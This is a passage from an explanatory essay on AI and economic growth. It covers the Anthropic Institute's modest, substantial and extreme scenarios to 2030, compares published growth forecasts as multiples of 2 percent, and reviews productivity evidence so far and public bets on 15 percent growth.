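The most detailed recent model comes from the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research institute. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) trace what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy up to 2030. Their model includes weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. They do not say how likely each scenario is.

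| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or companies use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity when they use it | × 1.35 | × 1.57 | × 2.2 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
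| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Multiple of 2 percent | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

The first two rows multiply to give the share of work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The effect on total factor productivity is then roughly

rise in productivity = 0.6 × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is in logarithms. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14 percent. Output rises by more than twice that because machines take over work that people did, and companies invest in more of them. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than without AI, and this contributes more to output than the rise in productivity does.

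Faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas grows 2.02 percent a year, compared with 1.67 percent without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out some important feedbacks between research and automation, so they think their estimate of this effect is probably too low. Gains from AI improving itself enter the model only through the assumed rise in productivity. The model therefore reaches 15 percent growth by fitting a large one-time gain into a few years, without the feedback that Davidson describes.

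This makes 15.4 percent hard to compare with the growth rates behind historical multiples, which are averages over decades or millennia. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, output in the extreme scenario grows 9.6 percent a year on average, a multiple of 4.8. By then AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The model leaves out robots and stops at 2030, so it cannot show whether growth would stay high once AI has taken over the rest.

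The scenario also shows why Moll and Imas worry about demand. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Output can grow this fast only if those owners spend or invest that income. The model assumes they do, and it includes no way for job losses to reduce demand.

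### Forecasts as multiples

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham (2025) has collected many of them. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages collapse if AI can do all work within 20 years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts 7 percent growth, which the investment manager ARK Invest considers plausible, with Acemoglu's estimate that AI might add 0.1 percentage points a year.

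Survey forecasts fall near the bottom of that range. Davidson cited an older survey in which economists expected world output per person to grow 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, but he objected that nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI. A survey reported in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) partly addresses this objection. Economists and AI experts expected major progress in AI but growth similar to today's. When asked to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they still predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025.

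The Forecasting Research Institute also found that about 80 percent of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The economist Gad Levanon is somewhat more optimistic, expecting growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

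The table divides each rate by 2 percent. Some forecasts are for total output and others for output per person, which makes a noticeable difference only near the top.

| Forecast | Growth (% a year) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, next few years | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Anthropic Institute, modest scenario | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Levanon, to 2031 | 3–4 | 1.5–2 |
| Surveyed experts, 2050, if AI advances extremely fast | 3.5 | 1.8 |
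| Moll and Imas, next 10 to 15 years | 4–5 | 2–2.5 |
| Charles Jones, if AI automates nearly all weak links | over 5 | over 2.5 |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial scenario | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| ARK Invest | 7 | 3.5 |
| Amodei | 10–15 | 5–7.5 |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme scenario | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | 18 | 9 |
| Epoch AI's model, 30 percent of tasks automated | over 20 | over 10 |
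| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30 | 15 |

Most of the figures above 5 percent are conditional on AI taking over a large part of all work, and do not account for how likely that is. Some of the disagreement is therefore about automation rather than economics. But the surveyed experts gave a multiple below 2 even when told to assume extremely rapid progress, so they must also expect slow adoption or weak links that strongly limit growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI, and reports that they remained far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground.

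### What the economy shows so far

American output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since 2019, no faster than its long-run average. At an event at Harvard in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, attributed the delay in productivity gains from AI to the work of reorganising companies (赵 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, in Chinese). He said the range of tasks that AI models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months, but companies have to reorganise their data and give the models the right background information before they benefit much.

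McCrory estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on the time people save on tasks they already give to Anthropic's models. Added to 2 percent growth, this gives a growth multiple of 1.9. Moll and Imas doubt the estimate's assumption that the savings will spread gradually through the whole economy over the next decade.

The lack of a jump so far is weak evidence against fast growth later. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of workers' tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. By their formula, AI had raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent in total by then, far too little to stand out from normal variation. All three scenarios start from the same estimates and diverge mostly after 2027.

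A better early sign is how quickly AI's share of work grows. The scenarios require it to rise from 1.4 percent to 4, 12 or 30 percent in three and a half years. In the extreme scenario, it has to double about every nine and a half months. The available figures count the companies that pay for AI, not the work they do with it. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that 56.1 percent of companies were paying for AI in August 2026, up just 0.4 percentage points in a month. Its economist told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that makes most office workers much more productive.

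AI-related investment is also already adding to growth. A report cited by EconoTimes found that it contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth in the four quarters to September 2026. Building data centres raises GDP while it lasts, as any construction boom does, but it does not show that AI can replace workers. The newsletter Import AI describes an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. That output is under 1 percent of the economy, and the growth rate counts improvements in the models as extra output, so it is a better measure of how fast AI is advancing than of how much richer it is making people.

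### A bet on 15 percent growth

Some participants in this debate have bet on the outcome. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics some day include AI systems.

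In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to put up the money in advance.

At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth makes sense for anyone who puts its probability above 20 percent. MacAskill's side could therefore consider 15 percent growth unlikely and still expect to profit. EconoTimes reported that by November Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the fast-growth side, and Hanson was supporting Moll. Hanson's choice fits his later forecasts that the world economy will shrink before human-level AI is likely to arrive.

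A separate bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders uses a threshold close to Davidson's. Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*.

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would just meet the 15 percent threshold. Its 15.4 percent growth rate is a logarithmic change, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent, or slightly over 16 percent after subtracting population growth. In the substantial scenario, Moll's side would win even if growth had risen to 2.7 times its normal rate.
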